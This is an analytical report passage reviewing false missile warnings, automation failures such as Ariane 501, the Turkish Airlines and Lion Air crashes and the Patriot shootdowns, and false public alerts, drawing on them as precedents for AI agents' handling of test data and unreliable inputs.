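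NORAD followed its procedure and called Greenland to have someone check the radar, as Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* recounts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations, which was also a good reason to doubt the attack.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that NORAD went to its highest level of alert. The National Security Archive, which published extracts from a top-secret 1975 history of the warning systems, says that people quickly understood the report to be false. The second account is probably safer to rely on because it is closer to the official record, but both could be true if the alarm was brief and intense.

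The figure of 99.9 percent may have been correct as an answer to a narrower question, since the radar had certainly detected something large. But its designers had not allowed for the moon, so the system could not give that explanation any weight. A classifier that can choose only between "missiles" and "noise" will label the moon as missiles, possibly with great confidence.

### Mount Hebo, 1979

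On 3 October 1979, "high confidence" caused similar trouble when the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported the missile that had alarmed Odom. He told Brzezinski that another radar had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks before. Odom wrote that this report "was accurate" in that the radar was tracking something, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. The operators were confident that the radar was working and had detected an object, but their confidence was much weaker evidence of what the object was.

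Officials later attributed the Mount Hebo alarm to falling debris as well. Hart and Goldwater attributed it to a rocket body in a low orbit, close to re-entering the atmosphere. GAO gave the cause in almost the same words the next year, and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also attributes the alarm to a space object.

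But two days after the alarm, Odom had told Brzezinski that, after further investigation, a decaying Soviet object looked "less probable" as the cause. There was no sign of a malfunction either, and the radar's software was supposed to tell falling debris from missiles. Odom thought the cause might stay uncertain indefinitely.

Tracking records would have allowed analysts to identify the rocket body in the following months, but later reports may instead have repeated a plausible guess as fact. GAO's agreement adds little because its report is inconsistent about another alarm, that of 15 March 1980, which it blames on the Mount Hebo radar but lists as a Soviet training launch. The Air Force's inspector general counted this type of radar as one of only two failures among the nine warning programmes he examined, and found no main cause for its poor performance. The rocket body is still the most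 likely explanation, but the documents do not establish it.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a night when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. After midnight, the satellite system he was monitoring reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

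The usual explanation for the alarm starts with the satellites' viewing angle. A satellite looking straight down at a missile field has to pick out a rocket's hot exhaust against the Earth's bright surface, with its clouds, snow and reflected sunlight. To avoid this problem, Soviet designers put their satellites into long, elliptical orbits from which the American missile fields appeared at the edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile would then appear against the blackness of space.

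This arrangement was vulnerable to sunlight reflecting off high clouds near the edge of the disc straight towards the satellite. It was afternoon over the American missile fields, a few days after the autumn equinox, and the sun, clouds and satellite had lined up so that the reflections were bright enough to resemble rocket exhaust. The sensor was detecting real light but could not identify the sun as its source.

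This also explains why the alarm repeated. All five launch reports came from the same system while the same conditions lasted, so the later reports did not confirm the first. A satellite watching from another angle would have been a much better check, since it would probably not have caught the same reflections.

According to Physics Today, Petrov later gave three main reasons for his decision. He thought a real American attack would involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system. The ground-based radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

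His distrust of the satellites was probably the best of these three reasons, because the system was new and he knew its faults. The radars could not have detected missiles until minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of radar detections could support his judgement afterwards but could hardly have guided his first report. His argument from the small number of missiles depended on a guess about American plans. Soviet leaders were worried about a limited strike that would kill them and cut their communications, and they later built Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system, largely in response to that fear. Five missiles might have been enough to start such an attack. In later interviews he said he had been about 50 percent confident in his judgement.

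Retellings have exaggerated Petrov's role. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes him acting on a gut feeling, against protocol, and possibly preventing an all-out nuclear war. Podvig questions the popular version in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and several more senior people would have had to believe it before the Soviet Union fired a missile. They would also have had some time to see whether the radars detected anything. But if Petrov had reported that the attack was real, his report would have reached frightened leaders in one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and nobody can say with confidence what they would have done.

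The evidence is also much thinner than for the American alarms. The story became public only in the 1990s, through the recollections of a retired Soviet general and then interviews with Petrov. Moscow has apparently never published its inquiry or the bunker's logs. The alarm and its general cause are not in serious doubt, but the minute-by-minute details of what Petrov thought and said come mostly from his own memory many years later. The case therefore only partly meets the condition about documents. It better meets the condition about recurrence, because designers of new sensors still cannot test them in every combination of light and weather before putting them to use.

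### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

A sensor can correctly detect a rocket in flight and still cause a false alarm. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands for training. One missile's projected path seemed to include the United States, so American officers held a threat assessment conference.

Russia had a similar alarm on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a large research rocket, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, which in its first minutes of flight resembled a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, far from Russia.

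Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, later described this as the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Those who share his view point out that the alarm reached the president, which no American alarm in 1979 or 1980 had done. Even a single missile could have looked like the start of an attack, because Russian planners feared that the Americans might begin by exploding one warhead at high altitude to blind Russian radars. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with a handful of missiles would therefore have been less reassuring here.

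Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian arms control negotiator, thought the danger had been greatly exaggerated. The briefcase connects the president with his military commanders and lets him authorise a launch, but switching it on does not authorise one. On this view, the system worked as intended. It alerted the president to an unidentified rocket, the radars kept tracking it, and the alarm ended when the rocket's path led away from Russia.

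Much of the disagreement is over whether activating the briefcase was a step towards launch or a precaution, like SAC starting its bombers' engines. The available evidence better supports calling it a precaution. No public evidence shows that anyone in Moscow recommended a launch, and the most dramatic detail comes from Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to appear firmly in command. The alarm still matters, because Russia might have responded very differently to the same rocket during a crisis with the United States.

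Both sides accept that the alarm was avoidable. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

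## Machines that acted on false readings

None of the false missile warnings could launch anything by itself. A person had to give the order, so officers could compare their screens with the sensor data first. Many automated systems act on a reading as soon as it arrives, or leave people very little time to object. Between 1996 and 2018, such systems acted on false readings or wrong identifications and destroyed a rocket, two airliners and two military aircraft.

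### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which was uncrewed, broke up about 40 seconds after taking off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that served no purpose after liftoff.

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling the nozzles of its main engine and boosters. A guidance unit measured the rocket's angle and motion and passed the figures to a flight computer, which pointed the nozzles. Before launch, the guidance unit also had to align itself by working out which way was down and which way was north. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let the alignment program run past the planned moment of lift-off so that, if they stopped the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart it without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not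 need the feature, but its guidance software was nearly the same, so the alignment program ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

The failure then went through six steps:

1. The alignment program calculated a number called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew far larger than the programmers had expected.
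2. The program tried to convert the number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The number did not fit, and the processor raised an error.
3. No code handled the error at that point. The guidance unit therefore followed its general rule for errors, which was to report a failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor.
4. The flight computer could not switch to the backup guidance unit, because that unit had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier.
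5. The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, a string of bits that described the state of its own computer. The flight computer read part of this pattern as flight data.
6. Acting on these meaningless figures, the flight computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters came loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

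Little more than two seconds passed between the failure of the guidance units and the break-up, so nobody could have stepped in.

The backup unit on Ariane 501 would have been a good defence against a broken part, but it added almost nothing against a speed too high for the units to handle. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in flight, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. In general, P(both fail) = P(*A* fails) × P(*B* fails | *A* fails). The two units had identical hardware and software and were measuring the same flight, so any speed that was too high for one was too high for the other, and the second probability was close to 1.

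The board thought the shutdown rule, more than the overflow, caused the rocket's loss. Ariane's engineers had assumed errors would come from random hardware faults, and for those it makes sense to switch off the faulty unit and use the other. On this flight, the rule switched off two working units because of a number that was no longer needed. The units could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's angle.

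The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause an overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about horizontal bias, which nobody checked against Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.

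Simulated flights also failed to reveal the fault. Engineers ran many of them with much of the real equipment connected, but in 1992 they decided to use software models in place of the real guidance units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their technical reasons as valid but still thought they had taken a definite risk, because feeding simulated acceleration signals to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the problem.

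Among the cases where a machine acted by itself, Ariane 501 most resembles test data in a live channel. The diagnostic pattern was a legitimate message about a computer, but the flight computer read it as measurements of the rocket. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it took an error code from a software tool for the answer to its question. The case meets all four conditions for a precedent, and it meets the recurrence condition more clearly than most cases do.

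### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) found that the accident began with a false height reading of −8 feet.

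The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground. The left one supplied the autothrottle, the system that controls engine power. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left one had marked its reading as faulty, but the left one marked −8 feet as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it. Investigators never established what caused the false reading. The altimeter's manufacturer suggested that the signal might have passed directly from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one.

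The autothrottle is supposed to cut the engines to idle for touchdown when the aircraft is below 27 feet. It did so at about 2,000 feet, as soon as the crew had set the flaps and begun their descent. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept raising the nose to make up for the lost speed and stay on the normal path to the runway.

- **10:15 to 10:23.** A landing gear warning sounded four times, and the captain's display showed −8 feet. The captain remarked, "radio altimeter".
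- **About 10:24:20.** The engines went to idle, and the word RETARD, the name of the landing mode, appeared on both pilots' displays.
- **10:24:36.** The safety pilot, a third pilot who was there to watch a training flight, pointed out that a radio altimeter had failed. The captain agreed.
- **10:25:23.** At 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots that the crew had selected. The frame around the speed display later changed colour and began to flash.
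- **10:25:47.** At 460 feet, the stick shaker went off. This device vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift.
- **10:25:56.** The crew applied full power, but the aircraft had already stalled, and the remaining 350 feet were not enough for a recovery.

The nine seconds after the stick shaker began warning of a stall were probably decisive. The first officer pushed the throttles forward almost immediately. The captain then took over the controls, which seems to have interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began, but nobody advanced the throttles again for another six. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the aircraft would have flown on normally if the crew had carried out the recovery procedure correctly and immediately.

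The pilots had therefore known for at least a minute before the stall warning that an altimeter was wrong. They did not know that the autothrottle depended on it, because their manuals and training did not cover this. The loss of power was also hard to notice. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal path, so it had to slow down and descend anyway, and the crew would have expected the engines to idle. They were also late with their landing checklist, and their airline's rules required them to break off the approach at 1,000 feet if they had not finished it.

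Boeing had looked at two similar incidents in 2004, in which a false height triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that this was not a safety problem, since pilots had enough warnings to step in and the fault was unlikely to occur below 500 feet. Some evidence supported the first reason, as the same aircraft had gone into landing mode too early on two recent flights and both crews had landed safely. Boeing estimated that in 2008 an altimeter gave a wrong height without a warning 456 times across the fleet, about once every 17,500 flight hours. Only two reports that year concerned the landing mode.

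Pilots' reports understated how often the false readings occurred. Recorders on the accident aircraft captured 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few of them. Crews often saw no reason to report a problem they had dealt with if it did not return on the next flight. Boeing was relying on pilots to catch the error, and the unreported cases left the company with less evidence of how often they had to do so.

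A partial remedy had existed since 2006 on new aircraft with a different make of autothrottle. Their software compared the two altimeters and allowed the landing mode only if the readings were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use this software. After the accident, investigators tested both makes and found that the comparison did not always prevent the error. The newer autothrottle would also act on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable, which its designers had never intended.

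### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, the pilots of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 had even more time to respond. The plane crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests indicated that they would change how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To address this, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured this angle, but MCAS read only one per flight, starting with the left after the aircraft was powered on and then alternating.

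Mechanics had replaced the left-hand sensor the day before the crash. A workshop had miscalibrated the replacement during an earlier repair, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The accident flight was the first of the day, so MCAS was using that sensor. On the next flight it would have used the right-hand sensor, which was working properly.

The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for almost the whole flight. The crew saw messages that their two airspeed readings disagreed, and then their two altitude readings. MCAS first commanded the nose down about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully retracted. The crew extended the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS, and retracted them nearly three minutes later. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six and a half minutes.

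Each time, the captain used a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up. But using that switch also reset MCAS, which waited five seconds and then pushed the nose down again because the sensor was still reading high. The captain kept the aircraft under control this way until he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer made shorter corrections, which did not cancel out MCAS's commands. He was soon pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, more than the 75 pounds the regulations allowed for. The recording stopped a minute after he took control.

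A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have pointed the crew to the cause. The aircraft was supposed to display one, but a software mistake had tied it to an optional gauge that only about a fifth of airlines bought, and Lion Air had not bought it. The flight manual also did not mention MCAS.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before and landed safely. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and twelve nose-down commands, they turned off the electric motor that moved the tail. They reported some of the faults afterwards, but did not mention the stick shaker or having to turn off the motor. As with the false height readings at Turkish Airlines, the crew handled the fault safely but left too little information to warn the next crew.

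Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within about three seconds and fully undo it. On both flights the captain did pull back on the column within two or three seconds, but the crews did not consistently undo the whole movement. Boeing had also tested the hazard in a simulator with a tail movement of only 0.6 degrees, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for low speeds. The tail could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected commands could use up that whole range.

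The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. The first three concern the design: wrong assumptions about pilots, the approval of a single sensor based on those assumptions, and the resulting weakness. The investigators also criticised how the crew handled the aircraft and communicated. Both criticisms can be fair, but the difference between the two flights suggests that the design relied on pilots to work out the cause of an unfamiliar fault under pressure, which only some would manage.

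False angle-of-attack readings were much rarer than false heights. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations, most of them due to failures of these sensors, in over 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in ten million hours. The fault was largely tolerable on earlier 737s because they had no equivalent of MCAS to act on it. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators again blamed a false angle of attack from a single source. World of Aviation reported that Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.

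### Patriot batteries in 2003

Two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq involved Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In the case with the fullest public record, a crew decided to fire.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

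The radar was tracking a real object, as the radar in Greenland had been when it detected the moon, but Patriot's computer misclassified it. The computer identified missiles partly by how they flew, and its criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

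The crew had three possible ways to check the classification, and none of them worked.

- They could send the aircraft an electronic query. Coalition aircraft carried equipment that answered with a code, and the Patriot crew tried an encrypted version of this query. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure in its equipment that the cockpit did not show. There was also a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. It might not have helped, since a power failure could have silenced both.
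- They could ask someone with a better view. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had little idea of what else was in the air.
- They could wait. The Tornado's path was about to change, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Their training, however, had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

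The missing reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it must have seemed, because an aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply. If 1,000 friendly aircraft flew a similar path for every anti-radiation missile aimed at a battery, and one in 100 of them failed to reply, there would be ten silent friendly aircraft for each missile. These numbers are invented, but coalition aircraft did vastly outnumber Iraqi missiles, and a crew trained on generic threats had little practice thinking about false alarms.

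In the crew's defence, waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The inquiry found they had followed their rules of engagement, but criticised those rules as too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

In April, after a false missile track, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly, according to The Register (2004). Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that when a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, the pilot attacked the system's radar, though nobody was hurt.

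The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board's main criticisms were that the systems had too much autonomy and their operators too small a role in choosing targets, that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that there was no good way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These problems were already known. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

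The board also judged Patriot a substantial success, because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft make eleven engagements, which fits the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 percent for the share that hit friendly forces. According to the laboratory's report, this rate was unacceptable and prompted a general to ask for a study of the human factors. The two judgements are compatible, because the system was good at hitting its targets but much worse at identifying them.

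The Tornado case suggests that giving operators more control would not have been a sufficient remedy, because they already had the final decision. They lacked the means to question the computer, and they may have lacked the skills as well. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". Training people to trust the system can only add to the automation bias that experimenters have found elsewhere.

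### Sources, time and signs of doubt

| Case | Sources of the reading | Time to object | Did the machine show doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Two guidance units with the same flaw | About two seconds, with nobody able to act | Yes, the unit reported its own failure |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | One altimeter of two; the other was right | About 85 seconds from engine idle to stall warning | No, the altimeter marked −8 feet as valid |
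| Lion Air 610 | One sensor of two; the other was right | About nine minutes from the first nose-down command | Only indirectly, through airspeed and altitude warnings |
| Patriot and the Tornado | One radar, plus a query that got no answer | About one minute | No, the screen showed a missile |

The time people had to respond mattered less than what happened while they were still unsure. NORAD's officers needed about six minutes to deal with the false attack warning in November 1979, and nobody launched while it was in doubt. The Lion Air pilots had longer, but MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and they never found the solution that had saved the aircraft the night before. The Patriot case fell in between, because the system needed the crew's decision to fire, but their training had taught them to treat delay as the greater danger.

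Both airliners carried a second sensor that was working correctly, but the automatic system that caused the trouble did not use it. Comparing the two readings would have shown that something was wrong, though not which sensor was at fault. When two sensors disagree, the safest response is usually for the automatic system to switch itself off and alert the pilots. That is acceptable for an autothrottle or MCAS because pilots can fly without them. Ariane 5 could not fly without guidance, so it needed a second unit that would not fail in the same way, or a unit that kept working after a minor error.

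Ariane 501 is also the only one of the four cases in which the faulty equipment reported its own failure, but the report did not help because the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. The pilots in both airline cases did have an alternative, because the first officer's instruments used the good sensor.

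## Drills, test data and old news released as real

Between 2008 and 2026, drills, test data, faulty readings and one six-year-old news story reached the public or a market through channels that people normally had good reason to trust. Someone who receives a missile warning on a phone, or sees a share price halve on a screen, has little besides the channel's reputation to help judge whether it is real, whereas a pilot with a false height reading usually has a second instrument to compare it with.

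### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 on a Saturday morning, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "this is not a drill". A correction went out over the same channels 38 minutes later.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the false missile alert in Hawaii. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, FCC attorney Wiley (2018) described to the commissioners how the alert went out. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by the state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), added details from inside the watch centre.

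Staff at Hawaii's emergency management agency had practised their missile checklist 26 times before. A supervisor would telephone the watch centre, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile. The warning officers then worked through six actions, five of which they only pretended to do, such as sounding the sirens and closing the steel doors. For the sixth, an officer actually logged into the working alert software and sent a test message, which was supposed to go no further than a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

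On 13 January the midnight shift ran the drill without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run it again, unannounced, at the 8 a.m. change of shift, because a handover would be a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor heard about the plan but thought it was only for the outgoing staff, and so was not in the right place to supervise when the call came.

The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between was the text of a real public alert, including the contradictory sentence "this is not a drill". Wiley treats that sentence as a departure from the drill's script. But Oliveira, who recommended removing such phrases from the drill, says the supervisor took the recording from the checklist manual, so the agency's own paperwork may have been at fault.

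Oliveira found that everyone else in the room clearly heard "exercise". The officer at the alert terminal wrote afterwards that he had heard only "this is not a drill" and believed the missile was real. He chose the live alert from a drop-down menu that listed both test and live alerts. The software displayed the same prompt it used before tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked "yes".

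It is uncertain whether he told the truth about what he believed. He refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, and Wiley said they could not fully judge his credibility, though he had correctly remembered the sentence in the recording. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the FCC accepted his account in its final report. Oliveira recorded that the man's colleagues said he had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

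The answer affects which safeguard would have worked. If he had picked the wrong line on the menu, a prompt that named the action ("send a real missile alert to the public?") would probably have stopped him. If he thought a missile was coming, the prompt probably would not have stopped him, because it described what he meant to do. Requiring a second person's approval covers both possibilities. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that this requirement would have prevented the alert, since the officer who sent it was the only one with the mistaken belief.

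He could also have called Pacific Command, which knew there was no missile. But alerting the public was step 3 on the checklist, and communicating with Pacific Command didn't appear until step 14. That order makes sense when a missile may be minutes away, but it left the incoming call as his only evidence. After he clicked to send the alert, the phone companies and most broadcasters relayed it within seconds. McGinnis explained that neither network gives them discretion to question an alert.

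If the officer's account is true, he mistook a test for a real event, and so did everyone who believed the message on their phone. The case meets all four conditions for a precedent. An AI agent that uses the same credentials for test and live tools could easily send the same kind of message.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

Officials knew about the mistake almost immediately.

- **8:08.** The alert sounded on the officer's own phone. The head of the agency called the watch centre and learned that it was false.
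- **8:12.** A supervisor told the officer to cancel the alert, but he sat without responding, so a colleague took his mouse and did it. The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching any more phones. It sent nothing to people who had already received it.
- **8:13 to 8:26.** Staff contacted county officials and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines.
- **8:20.** The agency announced on social media that there was no threat. Governor David Ige passed this on four minutes later. He said he could not do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password.
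- **8:27.** Staff met to discuss sending a correction to phones and broadcasters.
- **8:30.** They reached FEMA at the second attempt and agreed within 45 seconds on which type of message to use.
- **8:45.** The correction went out.

The agency mistakenly believed that it had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. A federal inspector general later confirmed that it needed no approval, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The timeline shows that this belief added only about four minutes to the delay, though it features prominently in accounts of it. Nineteen minutes passed between the first sign of the mistake and the meeting about a correction, and writing and sending the message took another 14 minutes after the call to FEMA.

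The correction was delayed mainly because nobody had prepared for a false alert. The checklist had no step for one, and the software had no template for a correction. The agency's planners had already noticed that they needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira thought the delay would not have happened if they had written one in the previous two months.

### Pickering, 12 January 2020

Two years later, phones across Ontario displayed an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant. This time there was no simulated emergency. The Government of Ontario traced the alert to a routine that duty officers followed at every shift change. They logged into the live alert system to check that it worked, logged out, and then sent a practice message on a separate training system. One officer sent a ready-made nuclear warning from the live system, believing they had switched to the training one.

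The two systems used the same log-in and templates, and an officer could have both open at once. They differed mainly in their fonts, background colours and the words "live" and "training". The practice templates carried no "exercise" label, so the public could not have known from the message that it was a test. The live system required the officer to re-enter a password before sending, but this did not prevent the mistake.

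The officer in Hawaii said he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. The officer in Ontario mistook a live system for a training system (a real-as-test error), and the public then mistook his practice message for a real one. The same event can therefore be one kind of error for the sender and the opposite kind for the recipients.

The Ontario officer recognised the mistake at once, but the correction took 108 minutes. Nobody referred to the written procedure for ending false alerts. Supervisors were unsure whether to send a second alert to every phone. Pelmorex, the company that runs the network, advised against it, arguing that another intrusive alert would undermine public trust. Senior officials also spent time on a brief, unrelated loss of power at the plant. They approved the wording of a correction at 8:43, then edited it, and the message went out at 9:11.

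Trainees had brought up the Hawaii alert during a course two months earlier, but they received no specific instructions on how to prevent or respond to a similar incident.

### False public warnings without a drill

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when no earthquake had occurred. *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reported that the alert reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away.

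The alert came from faulty input, not a test. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes it to readings from five stations. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data centres were malfunctioning. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). That rule is a good defence if stations fail separately, but here three of them failed together, much as the two guidance units on Ariane 501 had. If those three are counted as one source because their failures shared a cause, the five readings came from only three sources. A rule that required four stations with separate communication links might have blocked the alert,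 though it could also delay or miss warnings of real earthquakes in areas with few stations.

Staff on watch checked the data and withdrew the alert within several minutes. Checking the data before sending the alert would have used up the few seconds of warning that the system exists to provide. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED it was the first false alert of its kind to come from a problem in the field.

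Much less is known about the false alert in the United Arab Emirates on the evening of 26 June 2026. The interior ministry warned residents of a "potential missile threat" and sent another message minutes later, according to *UAE says technical malfunction in early warning system resolved* (The Peninsula, 2026). *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction* (Lacsina, 2026) reports that the country's emergency authority blamed a technical fault in its early warning system and apologised.

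On that explanation, this was also a fault. But "technical malfunction" could equally describe a test message that reached the live system, and the authority did not say what had failed, so the case doesn't meet the condition about documents. Residents had reason to believe the alert. Gulf Daily News' *UAE says false public warning caused by technical malfunction* reports that the authorities had sent real safety messages when Iran attacked targets in the Gulf during the US-Israeli war on Iran.

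### United Airlines, September 2008

Old news can mislead people as a drill can, because both describe something that is not happening now. In December 2002, UAL, the parent company of United Airlines, filed for bankruptcy. Nearly six years later, an old newspaper story about the filing was mistaken for new and cut UAL's share price by three quarters within minutes.

The story was still on the Florida Sun-Sentinel's website, and on the night of Saturday 6 September 2008 a link to it appeared in the site's list of popular business stories. Cohen (2008) explained for Google, in *Update on United Airlines story*, that the company's crawler, a program that looks for new pages, had visited at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time and found the new link 19 minutes later. Google News then listed the story as new.

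The story was missing its original publication date. The Register reported that it had no date stamp and that Google gave it the current date, 6 September. Google replied that the page gave the date as 7 September. Both accounts could be right if the newspaper's site printed the day's date on every page, because it was already Sunday, 7 September, in Florida.

Nothing happened for about 33 hours, by the Columbia Journalism Review's count. On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a firm that supplied news to Bloomberg's financial terminals, ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". The firm's publisher told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the story looked new because of its date and because the page around it mentioned a current hurricane. At 10:53 a.m. Eastern time the reporter posted the story to the terminals, where traders saw only a headline.

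The shares fell from $12.30 to as little as $3. *The persistent effects of a false news shock*, a Federal Reserve study, puts the fall at up to 76 percent before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. The price recovered once people realised the news was old, but it still ended the day 11.2 percent lower, at about $10.92. After three more trading sessions, it was still below the range predicted by the study's pricing model.

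The newspaper's owner, Tribune, pointed out that anyone who read the story would have seen that it was old, and that readers' comments below it dated from 2002 (Out-Law News (2008)). That is fair criticism of the reporter, but the traders could not see the text. Each step removed some of the evidence that could have exposed the mistake. The website left out the date, Google's program supplied a wrong one, and the terminals showed only the headline.

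A program made the first error and a person passed it on, apparently because the date the program gave looked trustworthy. The episode is a plain case of automation bias and meets all four conditions. It may be a closer precedent for AI than the missile alarms, since many AI systems now search the web and summarize what they find, and can easily leave out the source's date.

### Nasdaq prices and a 1925 earthquake

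On 3 July 2017, American stock markets closed three hours early for a holiday. At about 6:30 that evening, several financial websites showed Amazon and Microsoft losing more than half their value, according to Fortune (2017). More than a dozen securities appeared at the same price, $123.47.

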